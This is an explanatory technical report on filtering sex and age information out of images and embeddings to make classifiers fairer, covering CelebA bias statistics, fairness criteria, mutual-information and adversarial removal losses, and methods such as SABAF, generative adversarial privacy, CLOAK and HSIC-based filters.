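# Filtering Sensitive Attributes out of Images for Fairer Classification

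## The problem: classifiers that read sex or age from an image

Attribute filtering is a machine learning technique for making image classifiers depend less on personal characteristics such as sex or age. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that labels a picture as, for example, blond or not blond, or healthy or ill. Developers train the network on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting it until its answers match those labels as often as possible. The network can learn to use any pattern that improves the match. If the patients with some disease in a hospital's archive are older than the rest, signs of age in a scan help to predict the disease, and the network may come to rely on them. A filter is a separate network that changes each picture, or the list of numbers that represents it, before it reaches the classifier. The filter is meant to make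 the characteristic as hard to recover as possible while keeping everything else usable.

### Blond hair in CelebA

Much of the research uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as Male, Young, Blond Hair, Smiling and Eyeglasses.

CelebA's Male label records how annotators perceived a face, using only two values. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, treat these as "perceived binary categories" and note that the dataset's documentation gives little information about who assigned them or how they decided doubtful cases. Annotators do perceive this attribute fairly consistently. When two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the images for *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), they disagreed about Male on 23 and about Rosy Cheeks on 217. But their agreement doesn't show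 how the people in the photographs would describe themselves, and *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) rules out labelling gender identity from images altogether. In this report, "sex label" therefore means a perceived, binary label, and "women" and "men" mean the images with one value or the other. The Young label has a similar problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, noticed that the men labelled Young look much older than the women with the same label.

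For hair colour, *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) gives counts for each part of the dataset, which add up to the following totals.

| Sex label | Blond | Not blond | All | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28,234 | 89,931 | 118,165 | 24% |
| Men | 1,749 | 82,685 | 84,434 | 2% |

The odds of a blond label are about fifteen times as high for women as for men. Sex alone does not determine the label, since three in four women are not blond, but it helps when the hair could be dark blond or light brown. Over many thousands of training images, a network makes fewer errors if it uses cues to sex in the rest of the face to decide such cases.

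These classifiers are least accurate on blond men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on CelebA's 162,770 training images. Its accuracy on new images was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group. It had fitted the training images almost perfectly, including those in the rarest group, so the failure appeared only on new faces. Average accuracy can easily hide this failure because only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, and a network that misclassified all of them would lose less than a percentage point. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training still has this problem, with an accuracy of 95.83% on average and 30.6% in the worst group.

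The *protected attribute*, written A, is the characteristic that should not influence the prediction, in this example the sex label. The *target*, Y, is what the classifier is meant to predict, here blond hair. An image is *bias-aligned* if its combination of A and Y follows the correlation between them, and *bias-conflicting* if it goes against it.

| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | bias-aligned: 28,234 | bias-conflicting: 89,931 |
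| Men | bias-conflicting: 1,749 | bias-aligned: 82,685 |

Non-blond women are the largest of the four groups, but they count as "conflicting" because the convention follows the direction of the correlation and treats being female as a sign of blond hair.

Hair colour is a harmless target, which is partly why researchers like it. Other targets are less harmless. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) cites a collection of brain scans for diagnosing HIV in which the patients averaged 51 years old and the healthy controls 45. It also gives a more lopsided example from CelebA, where annotators saw heavy makeup on 66% of the women and 0.28% of the men.

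### Why deleting or balancing does not solve it

An analyst can delete the sex column from a table of loan applicants so that a model trained on the remaining data has no direct access to it, though other columns may still reveal it. A CelebA photograph is a grid of 218 by 178 pixels with three colour values each, or 116,412 numbers, none of which is the person's sex. Deleting the Male label leaves the pixels unchanged, and a network can infer the label from them. One classifier in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) predicts it correctly for 98.40% of the images in CelebA's validation set.

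Covering a single patch of the image does not hide a person's sex either, because several features correlate with it. Covering a necktie, for example, leaves stubble visible. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that more than 99.7% of the training images with a moustache, a goatee or a necktie also carry the label Male. In Park and He's audit, the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup correlate with Male at −0.79 and −0.67.

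Balancing the data looks more promising, but it can require discarding most of the images. CelebA's training set has 162,770 images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Cutting all four groups (blond and non-blond men and women) to that size would leave 5,548 images. This balances only one target against one attribute, and adding age would double the number of groups.

A larger objection to balancing than the loss of data is that it may not reduce the information about sex that a network adds to its answers. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise objects in photographs of people from the COCO dataset. They then trained a second classifier, an *attacker*, to guess from the network's answers alone whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. For comparison, they trained another attacker on the true object labels, with enough random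 errors added to match the network's accuracy. On the original data, the attacker did 9.93 percentage points better with the network's answers than with the true labels. After the researchers cut the data so that each object appeared equally often with men and with women, the gap was 10.37 points. On a second dataset, of actions, balancing took the gap from 20.47 to 21.63 points. Balancing did lower the attacker's raw accuracy on COCO from about 70% to 63%, so it reduced how much the labels themselves reveal about sex.

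Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled cues cause the bias. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking and, across the whole dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A network that uses children as a cue for cooking will then label images of women "cooking" too often, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking. The dataset can't be deliberately balanced for children until someone identifies them as a possible cue.

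### Three meanings of fair

Researchers judge the outcome by several criteria, and the three that matter here are defined by counts. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents them together. Our example has 1,000 women, 240 of them blond, and 1,000 men, 20 of them blond, which roughly matches the rates in CelebA. A positive prediction here is "blond"; in a real decision it might be granting a loan or an interview.

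*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group.

| Demographic parity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted blond | 130 | 130 |
| Positive rate | 13% | 13% |

Only 20 of the men are blond, so at least 110 of the positive predictions for men are wrong, and at least 110 blond women are missed. Enforcing parity causes errors like these when the groups differ in how common the target attribute is.

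A classifier satisfies *equal opportunity* if its true positive rate, the share of people truly in the positive class whom it labels positive, is the same in every group.

| Equal opportunity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly blond | 240 | 20 |
| Of these, predicted blond | 192 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |

*Equalized odds* also requires groups to have equal false positive rates, meaning the share of non-blond people whom the classifier wrongly calls blond.

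| Equalized odds | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly blond | 240 | 20 |
| Of these, predicted blond | 192 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Truly not blond | 760 | 980 |
| Of these, predicted blond | 76 (10%) | 98 (10%) |

This last classifier labels 268 women and 114 men as blond, so it satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. This conflict bears on whether filtering makes decisions fairer at all, because filtering is meant to achieve demographic parity. If a filtered image contains no information about sex, a classifier's output for it cannot depend on sex, so the positive rates for women and men must be equal.

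### Measuring what is left

"No information" has an exact meaning, and it rests on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

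*Mutual information* is the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the toss of a fair coin that you cannot see, and Z a friend's report of it. Then

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after you hear the report. A friend who always reports correctly supplies 1 bit. One who is right nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits, and one who answers at random supplies zero. In filtering, A is the protected attribute and Z is the filtered image or embedding, so the ideal is I(Z;A) = 0, which holds exactly when the two are statistically independent.

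The same arithmetic shows how strongly an attribute determines the target in a dataset. The blond label in CelebA has an entropy of 0.60 bits, which falls to 0.52 bits once the sex label is known, so sex removes about 13% of the uncertainty about hair colour. Li and colleagues use the remaining entropy, H(Y|A), to measure *bias strength*, and a smaller value means a stronger bias. They report 0.36 for the original training images, which is the same quantity in nats, units based on the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At H(Y|A) = 0 the attribute determines the target completely, as it would if every woman in the data were blond and no man were.

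### Where filters stand among the remedies

Some remedies change the training data. Developers can drop images from large groups, repeat images from small ones, or generate the missing images. Ramaswamy and colleagues generated images with a generative adversarial network, which turns a random list of numbers into a realistic picture. For each list, they computed a second list whose picture should keep the target attribute but switch the protected one. They added 160,000 of these pairs of pictures to the CelebA training set. They used one generator for all targets but still had to train a separate classifier for each target on the enlarged set.

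Other researchers keep the data unchanged and change what the training penalises. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the error of whichever group fares worst, instead of the average error. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on blond hair from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy by under three points. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the images inside a rare group change between training and use. Wang and colleagues instead penalise a network when an attacker can guess the attribute from its internal numbers. The best methods in Yazdan Parast and colleagues' comparison reach about 89% accuracy in the worst group, and any filter has to be compared with that figure. But these results are for one target. Sagawa and colleagues' method needs both the hair label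 and the sex label for every training image, and a developer who next wants to detect eyeglasses has to start again.

Another approach is to filter the image before classification. Li and colleagues train a network to compress a face image and rebuild it with the sex label set to a neutral value that weights male and female equally. The training losses penalise both remaining traces of sex and damage to the rest of the image. Because the output is also an image, any program that accepts photographs can use it. An earlier paper, *Fairness GAN* (2018), describes a method for generating a releasable copy of a biased dataset with the traces of discrimination reduced. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) applies reconstruction to CelebA's Attractive label, which annotators gave to 67.91% of the women and 27.93% of the men in the training set.

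The filter can also work on the *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image. In Yazdan Parast and colleagues' set-up, a large network with fixed weights turns each photograph into an embedding, and a small classifier makes its prediction from that. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells embeddings to firms the owner cannot control, some of which do not care about fairness and some of which actively want to discriminate. The owner therefore trains the embedding network against an attacker and sells only the embeddings it then produces. *Fairness GAN* objects that embeddings are not in the same space as the original data, which makes the change harder to inspect and the data harder to reuse. This matters less where developers already work from embeddings.

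A filter, of images or of embeddings, is useful because somebody can train it once and put it in front of any later classifier. Li and colleagues' filter needs images with sex labels but no target labels, which makes it *target-agnostic*. CelebA has 39 labels besides Male, so correcting for sex separately for each target means up to 39 rounds of work, plus another for each new target. Protected attributes are few, and the same labels for them can be used for every task. However, the people who train the filter do not know which cues a later classifier will need. Lipstick, for example, is evidence of sex, but it is also one of the 39 labels that somebody may want to predict.

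## How a filter learns to remove the attribute

The SABAF filter of Li and colleagues consists of an encoder and a decoder. Take a photograph x of a blond woman. The encoder compresses it into a list of numbers, z. The decoder builds an image from z and a value for the protected attribute. If that value is the photograph's true sex label, a, the decoder should return the original photograph. If it is a neutral value, a′, the decoder should return the same face and the same blond hair without the signs of sex. In symbols,

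z = G_enc(x), x̂ = G_dec(z, a), x′ = G_dec(z, a′),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x′ is the filtered image.

The neutral value, a′, is the same for every image, but its form depends on the attribute. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, the protected attribute is colour and a′ is one fixed RGB value, so every filtered digit should come out in the same colour. Sex has no such obvious neutral value. The decoder receives the sex label as two weights, (1, 0) for one label and (0, 1) for the other, and Li and colleagues set a′ to the uniform distribution, (0.5, 0.5). No training photograph has that label, so the training losses alone determine what a neutral face looks like.

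The true label matters only during training. Afterwards the decoder always receives a′, so the filter can process photographs whose sex label nobody knows.

### The two removal losses

Swapping a for a′ does nothing if z itself reveals the person's sex. If z still encodes stubble, the decoder can draw stubble whatever attribute value it receives. Li and colleagues therefore penalise I(Z;A), the mutual information between z and the sex label. They cannot compute it exactly, because they do not know the distribution of z, so they estimate it with an auxiliary network T:

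L_mi = max_T { E_real[T(z, a)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(z, a)] }.

T scores pairs of a z and a label. In real pairs, both come from the same photograph, while in shuffled pairs the label comes from a photograph picked at random. T learns to score real pairs high and shuffled pairs low. If z contains no information about sex, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the highest value T can reach on its training objective is zero.

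Suppose instead that z reveals sex perfectly and half the photographs show women. T can score matching pairs 3 and mismatched pairs −3. All real pairs match, so their average score is 3. Half the shuffled pairs match, so the other term is log((e³ + e⁻³)/2), or about 2.31. The estimate is the difference, 0.69 nats, which is almost exactly the one bit that a balanced sex label contains. T learns to raise this estimate while the encoder learns to lower it. The estimate can fall short of the true mutual information, so a weak T leaves some information unpenalised.

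The other removal loss applies to the images. A regressor R learns to predict the attribute from reconstructed images, and the filter then pays a penalty when R's answers differ from the intended values:

L_pred = ℓ(R(x̂), a) + ℓ(R(x′), a′).

For colour, ℓ is the squared error, and for sex it is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the intended label. With a′ = (0.5, 0.5), the penalty on the filtered image is smallest, at 0.69, when R gives each sex a probability of one half. If R is 95% sure of either sex, the penalty rises to 1.52.

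Li and colleagues checked whether the filter needs both losses by switching them off one at a time. On Colored MNIST, colour remained visible in the digits whichever loss was off. On CelebA, they trained a new classifier to predict sex from the filtered images and tested it on equal numbers of women and men.

| Filter | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|
| No filter | 98.25% |
| Without the mutual-information loss | 95.36% |
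| Without the regressor loss | 97.27% |
| With both losses | 84.74% |

The likely explanation is that each loss covers a gap left by the other. The mutual-information loss does not constrain what the decoder draws when it receives a′. The regressor loss does, but R is a single classifier trained on reconstructions, never on filtered images. If z still contains signs of sex, the decoder can lower the regressor loss by changing only the cues R uses. Even with both losses, the new classifier was right about five times in six. Increasing the weight of either loss by a fifth lowered the new classifier's accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

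### Training once, then filtering the dataset

Two more losses keep the rest of the image intact and realistic. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the helper networks (T, R and a network that scores realism) at their own tasks. The second adjusts the filter's encoder and decoder to reduce the weighted sum of all four losses.

After this stage, Li and colleagues freeze the filter's weights. They run the biased training set through the filter and train an ordinary classifier on the filtered copies, with no fairness term in its loss. The filter needs no hair labels and the classifier needs no sex labels, so different people could train them on different data. The filter can learn from the biased training set or from auxiliary data, meaning extra images labelled only for sex.

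A drawback of the separation is that any signs of sex that survive the filter still help to predict blond hair in the biased training set, and ordinary training doesn't discourage the classifier from using them.

The filter isn't tailored to one classifier. FAAP, another image filter, is trained against a single existing classifier, which stays fixed. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports a CelebA experiment in which FAAP made that classifier's predictions fairer, but the improvement disappeared when a smaller network was trained on the filtered images.

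### Origins: censoring and generative adversarial privacy

SABAF belongs to a line of work that began with two networks in competition. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained an encoder together with an *adversary*, a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the encoder's output. (Below, "adversary" means a classifier that learns alongside the filter, and "attacker" means one that somebody trains or applies afterwards.) They combined three terms:

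L = αC + βD + γE.

C is the error in reconstructing the input, D measures the adversary's success, and E is the error in predicting the target. The encoder minimises L while the adversary maximises it. If D were the only term, the encoder could defeat any adversary by turning every input into the same numbers, so L must include at least one of the other terms. Setting γ to zero removes the need for target labels, which makes the method target-agnostic.

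Edwards and Storkey used that setting for their only experiment on images. They took 10,168 photographs of faces and pasted text onto half of the training images. The network learned to remove the text without seeing the same photograph both with and without it. Pasted text is unrelated to the face underneath, so removing it requires no sacrifice of other information, as Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*. The signs of a person's sex are spread over the whole face, and Edwards and Storkey left "removing gender from a face" to future work as a more challenging problem.

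Edwards and Storkey also found this kind of training unstable. A poor adversary gives the encoder uninformative feedback, and one that is too good gives it almost no indication of which small change would help. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%. This sometimes improved the results. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) also notes that a stronger adversary may still recover information that a weak one missed.

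Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Privacy*, connected this competition to mutual information. In their framework a privatizer g turns an image X into a changed image X′, and an adversary h predicts the private attribute from X′. They solve

min_g max_h −L(h, g), subject to E[d(X′, X)] ≤ D,

where L is the adversary's expected loss, d measures how far the changed image is from the original, and D is a *distortion budget*. Without the budget, the privatizer could return a blank image. Huang and colleagues prove that if L is the log-loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, the problem is equivalent to minimising the mutual information between X′ and the attribute within the budget. If L simply counts errors, the solution instead minimises how often the best possible guess is right. Training against a classifier and penalising I(Z;A), as SABAF does, are therefore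 two routes to a similar goal. The proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible one for every privatizer, however, and a trained network only approximates it.

An earlier version, *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017), includes a simple case with binary data. As the distortion budget grows, the mutual information between the output and the attribute falls until the two are independent. Distortion beyond that point brings no further benefit.

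The first experiments on faces, by Huang and colleagues, used GENKI, a small set of 1,940 greyscale photographs, with sex as the private attribute. The adversary's accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and the filter mostly changed the eyes, nose, mouth, beard and hair. In *Finding Solutions to Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2018), accuracy for sex on GENKI fell from 73% to 53%, while accuracy for smiling rose from 70% to 77%. This is weak evidence of removal, because a classifier that is only 73% accurate on unaltered faces is a poor attacker. A test on photographs of hands started with a more accurate classifier. Its accuracy for sex fell from 91.6% to 58.7%, while accuracy for skin, side of the hand and decoration changed by at most 0.1 points.

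### Wrong, unsure or replaced

Martinsson and colleagues took generative adversarial privacy as their baseline and asked what effect the filter should have on its adversary. Suppose the private attribute is smiling, and the adversary sees a photograph of a smiling person and assigns probability p to the person smiling.

One approach trains the filter to make the adversary wrong, by moving p towards 0 for photographs of smiling people and towards 1 for photographs of unsmiling people. Another trains the filter to make the adversary unsure, by moving everyone's p towards 0.5, where the entropy of the adversary's answer reaches its maximum of one bit. Martinsson and colleagues propose replacing the attribute. Their filter first makes the adversary unsure, and then another network, the generator, adds either a smile or a neutral mouth, chosen at random with equal probability.

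They illustrated the difference with points on a plane. One group clusters around (−1, 1) and the other around (1, −1), and the private attribute is each point's group. A classifier separates the groups with a boundary between them.

When Martinsson and colleagues trained the filter to make the adversary wrong, it moved each group across the boundary, leaving two clear clusters that had swapped sides. This fools the old classifier completely but hides almost nothing, because an attacker who notices the swap can reverse every answer. In terms of mutual information, always reporting the opposite of a coin toss supplies one bit, the same as always reporting the true result.

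Huang and colleagues' theorem rules out this outcome as a solution, because the best adversary for the swapped points would separate them easily. During training, however, the filter responds to the current adversary, and the quickest way to increase that adversary's errors is to push points across its boundary.

With the entropy goal, all the points moved towards the boundary. This brought the groups closer together but left them between the original clusters, where few real points lie. Martinsson and colleagues suspect that in photographs this could make it obvious that somebody has censored the image. With replacement, each point landed in one of the two original clusters at random. The output looked almost exactly like the original data, but with the two groups thoroughly mixed.

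For sex, SABAF uses the entropy goal, since a′ = (0.5, 0.5) rewards an image for which the regressor scores both sexes equally. SABAF's regressor is trained only on reconstructions, while the adversary of Martinsson and colleagues keeps training on filtered images as the filter improves, a difference that may matter.

### Attackers retrained on filtered faces

On CelebA, Martinsson and colleagues reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and filtered them to hide whether the person was smiling, under four distortion budgets. They trained new attackers on filtered images with the true labels and tested them on held-out filtered images. This test is demanding because the attackers can learn to use any trace the filter leaves. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, where 50% is chance.

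| Method | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 89.3% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Generator alone | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Filter and generator | 88.7% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 54.1% |

At the smallest distortion budget, all three methods left the smile almost fully readable. The filter alone made no progress until the largest budget, where the combined method reduced attackers' accuracy to near chance. The combined method worked best at every budget, but the amount of distortion mattered more than the choice of method.

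Testing the filter only against a classifier trained on the original photographs would have been misleading. Martinsson and colleagues measured how often such a classifier detected the new, randomly chosen smile, and at the smallest distortion budget it did so 82.4% of the time. Since the new value has no connection to the old one, that classifier could have been right about the person's real expression only about half the time, which makes the filter look nearly perfect. At the same level of distortion, the retrained attacker recovered the real expression in 88.7% of cases.

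The generator fails without the filter because the new value is chosen at random. Half the time, that value matches the true one, and the generator can return the photograph almost unchanged. Otherwise, it has to alter the face. An attacker who can tell which faces were altered can then recover the true expression by reversing the visible one in those images and accepting it in the rest. Putting the filter first removes this clue because the generator then has to partly rebuild every image.

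Ordinary face editing has the same weakness. Martinsson and colleagues used StarGAN, a network that changes chosen attributes in photographs of faces, to set each expression at random. They describe the edited faces as very convincing to a human, yet retrained attackers recovered the true attribute with roughly 90% accuracy. StarGAN is trained to make edits that it can reverse, and Martinsson and colleagues suggest that this preserves the information a privacy filter should destroy.

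The benefit of replacement may also depend on the data. *Adversarial representation learning for private speech generation* (Ericsson, Östberg and colleagues, 2020) applied the same two networks to recordings of spoken digits to hide the speaker's sex. In spectrograms, which show sound as an image of frequency over time, the filter alone reduced a sex classifier's accuracy to 49.9% at the smallest budget, and adding the generator made little difference (48.7%). But the paper used only classifiers trained on the original recordings, the kind of test that hid the problem with smiles.

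### Removing lipstick changes apparent sex

Smiling is fairly easy to isolate because men and women both smile, but lipstick is harder. Martinsson and colleagues replaced the lipstick attribute at random, then used classifiers to check which other attributes had changed with it. Because the replacement was random, an edit that changed only lipstick would leave no correlation between lipstick and sex. They measured a correlation of −0.44, with "male" as the positive value, meaning that faces given lipstick also tended to look more female. The correlation with heavy makeup was 0.47. When they replaced smiling instead, the correlation with sex was only −0.07.

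Hiding sex can also remove information that a later classifier needs. When Martinsson and colleagues replaced sex at random, the new sex correlated with lipstick at −0.30 and with heavy makeup at −0.24. A filter that hides sex completely would therefore have to hide information about lipstick too. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise says CelebA is difficult because the many correlations among its labels make it hard to keep accuracy high for some attributes and low for others.

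### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Recent filters use newer networks, but it still matters whether the attacker is wrong or only unsure. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) edits X-rays with an encoder and decoder much like SABAF's. A setting, α, controls the attribute value the decoder receives: 0 keeps the patient's sex, 0.5 is neutral and 1 swaps it. The paper measures the result with AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

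| Edit | AUC for sex | AUC for age |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| Neutral (α = 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Swapped (α = 1) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An AUC of 0.02 for sex means that sex can still be predicted from the medical images, because reversing the classifier's scores would give an AUC of 0.98. Solomon and colleagues at one point describe scores below 0.10 as almost complete suppression of leakage, but elsewhere they say that the images now carry the opposite cues. This is the same swap as in the two-cluster example. The setting that removes information is the neutral one, which leaves an AUC of 0.83. Results of this kind are also hard to reproduce. The framework they built on had a reported AUC of 0.93 at the neutral setting with a different type of encoder, but when Solomon and colleagues trained that version themselves, the AUC stayed at 0.996.

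Another option is to convert all images to the same group. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a generator that changes medical images from one self-reported racial group to match those from another. A classifier trained on real images distinguished the groups with an AUC above 0.96 before the conversion and near 0.5 after it. That classifier was not trained on converted images, so an attacker retrained on them might still find traces of the original group.

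Diffusion models offer a more flexible design. Such a model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Yang and Ardakanian (2025), in *CLOAK*, steer these steps towards an attribute U that the user wants to keep and away from the true value S of a private one. They run the process on a compressed version of the data, z, which makes it cheaper, and favour versions of z according to

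p(z) · p(U | z) / p(S | U, z).

The numerator is large when z looks realistic and shows the wanted attribute. The denominator is small when a classifier gives a low probability to the person's true private value. That classifier is a separate, small network, so hiding age instead of sex requires replacing only the classifier. The wanted attribute, however, is part of the diffusion model's training. SABAF, in contrast, can use one filter for many targets but needs a new filter for each new protected attribute.

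Yang and Ardakanian tested CLOAK mostly on sensor recordings, but also on 19,975 face photographs from the Adience dataset, keeping the person's identity and hiding sex or age. Steering away from the true value is a version of the "wrong" goal, because with two sexes it pushes the image toward the other one. They limit this swap by tuning the strength of the steering and by also counting accuracy below chance as a failure. But they assume an attacker who doesn't know whether the data has been altered, and they measure privacy with classifiers trained only on raw data. The smile experiment shows that a retrained attacker can achieve a very different result from what such classifiers measure.

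Other recent methods differ more from SABAF. *PASS* (2025) hides attributes by substituting data at random. One of its CelebA tests suppresses the Male label while preserving Smiling and Young, and uses other labels, such as High Cheekbones, to check how well general features survive. *PrivMark* (2026) alters pixels to stop vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, from revealing personal attributes. Of the five kinds of attribute in its tests, gender was the hardest to suppress. A description can leave out a person's eye colour or weight, but it usually needs a gendered word, such as "he", "she", "man" or "woman", to refer to the person.

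## How a filter keeps the other attributes usable

With only the two removal losses, SABAF's decoder could output the same neutral face for everyone. Li and colleagues therefore add two losses to discourage this.

### Reconstruction and realism

One of these losses compares each photograph x with its reconstruction x̂, the image the decoder draws from z and the true sex label:

L_rec = E‖x − x̂‖₁.

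The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two images over all pixels and colour values. If the reconstruction of a blond woman has brown hair, every pixel of her hair adds to the loss. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to store in z everything the decoder needs, including hair colour, pose and glasses, except for sex, which the decoder receives separately.

This loss does not apply to the filtered image, x′. A filtered face has to differ from the photograph wherever sex shows, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalise exactly those changes. For x′, Li and colleagues use a looser test, which they take from a type of generative adversarial network called the Wasserstein GAN. A *critic*, D, gives every image a score and learns to score real photographs higher than filtered ones:

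L_adv = max_D { E[D(x)] − E[D(x′)] }.

The filter learns to close the gap. A constraint on D limits how much its scores can differ between similar images. Without it, D could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores.

The critic compares two collections of images, so it would not penalize a realistic face of somebody else. Only z links a filtered face to the original person, and no loss directly checks that the decoder uses z the same way when given the neutral value. The critic may also hinder removal of the sensitive attribute, because it learns what is realistic from photographs in which most people look clearly female or clearly male, while the regressor loss is lowest for a face that scores equally as both.

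The filter's encoder and decoder minimise a weighted sum of the four losses. With the weights that Li and colleagues recommend, it is

L_total = L_adv + 50 L_mi + 50 L_pred + 100 L_rec.

The losses have different scales, so a weight of 100 does not make reconstruction twice as important as removal. The critic, T and R train together, alternating with the encoder and decoder.

### What the reconstruction weight changes

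To measure the trade-off, Li and colleagues trained filters on CelebA with five weights on the reconstruction loss. For each filter, they trained new classifiers on the filtered images, one for sex and one for each of 23 other attributes. The test sets were balanced, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Reconstruction weight | Accuracy for sex | Average accuracy for 23 other attributes |
|---|---|---|
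| No filter | 98.25% | 78.08% |
| 0 | 70.89% | 43.83% |
| 10 | 76.21% | 60.81% |
| 50 | 81.48% | 71.43% |
| 100 (recommended) | 84.74% | 81.62% |
| 110 | 85.09% | 81.48% |

With the recommended filter, a classifier can still identify sex about 85% of the time, and the filter removes only a little over a quarter of the unfiltered classifier's advantage over guessing. Even the filter trained without the reconstruction loss, which ruined the images for the other 23 tasks, left sex identifiable in 71% of cases.

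More surprisingly, accuracy on the other attributes rose from 78.08% to 81.62% after filtering, even though a filter cannot add information about, for example, a person's hair. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on the original images uses sex as a proxy for the target. The proxy fails on a balanced test set, where sex and target are unrelated, so a classifier trained on filtered images, which cannot rely on sex, does better.

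Two other results in the paper support this explanation. Half the images in a balanced test set are bias-conflicting, and average accuracy on those rose from 71.85% to 78.76%. This implies that accuracy on the bias-aligned half rose only from 84.3% to 84.5%, so almost all the improvement came from images on which the proxy gives the wrong answer. The gain also depends on both removal losses. Average accuracy was 76.91% without the mutual-information loss and 73.54% without the regressor loss, both below the figure for unfiltered images. Rebuilding a face therefore seems to lower accuracy somewhat, but successful removal raises it by more. Raising either removal weight from 50 to 60 also lowered average accuracy, by one to two points.

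The recommended weights give the highest average in every comparison, so 81.62% is slightly optimistic if Li and colleagues chose the weights by these figures. The average also covers only attributes that the paper classes as unrelated to sex, which leaves out 16 of CelebA's 39 other labels. The omitted labels, which include lipstick, beards and neckties, are the ones a filter for sex is most likely to damage.

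Six existing methods, which had to train separately for each target, averaged between 78.43% and 81.14% on the same 23 tasks. SABAF averaged half a point higher than the best of them, well within the variation between training runs, but needed only one filter.

### Keeping what one task needs

A developer who knows the task in advance can let the filter discard more. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, argue that an image can be fair or unfair only in relation to a particular task, so they train their filter with target labels as well as sex labels.

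The filter turns an image x into a "fair" image x̃. A network already trained to recognise objects converts both into lists of features, written φ(x) and φ(x̃), and the difference between them is the *residual*:

r = φ(x) − φ(x̃).

Ideally, the fair image contains nothing related to sex and the residual contains everything the filter took out. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + λ₁‖x − x̃‖² + λ₂[HSIC(φ(x̃), A) − HSIC(r, A)].

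L_task is the error in predicting the target from the filtered image. The middle part keeps x̃ close to x. The bracketed part rewards a fair image that is independent of sex and a residual that depends on sex.

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence without an adversary. It works by comparing pairs. For every pair of photographs in a batch, it takes the similarity of their features and the similarity of their sex labels. If photographs with similar features also tend to share a sex label, HSIC is high. If the two kinds of similarity are unrelated, it is close to zero. For n photographs, the estimate is

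HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where K is the table of feature similarities, L is the table of label similarities, H subtracts the averages and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table.

Quadrianto and colleagues calculate the bracketed term only on images with a positive target label because they aim for equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. Sex may therefore remain visible in the other images.

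A test of the method used Adult, a table of 45,222 census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The filter returns a record with the same columns, such as education and marital status.

| Input to logistic regression | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 85.1% | 9.2 points |
| Filtered records | 84.2% | 5.6 points |
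| Embeddings from an adversarial method | 81.8% | 5.9 points |

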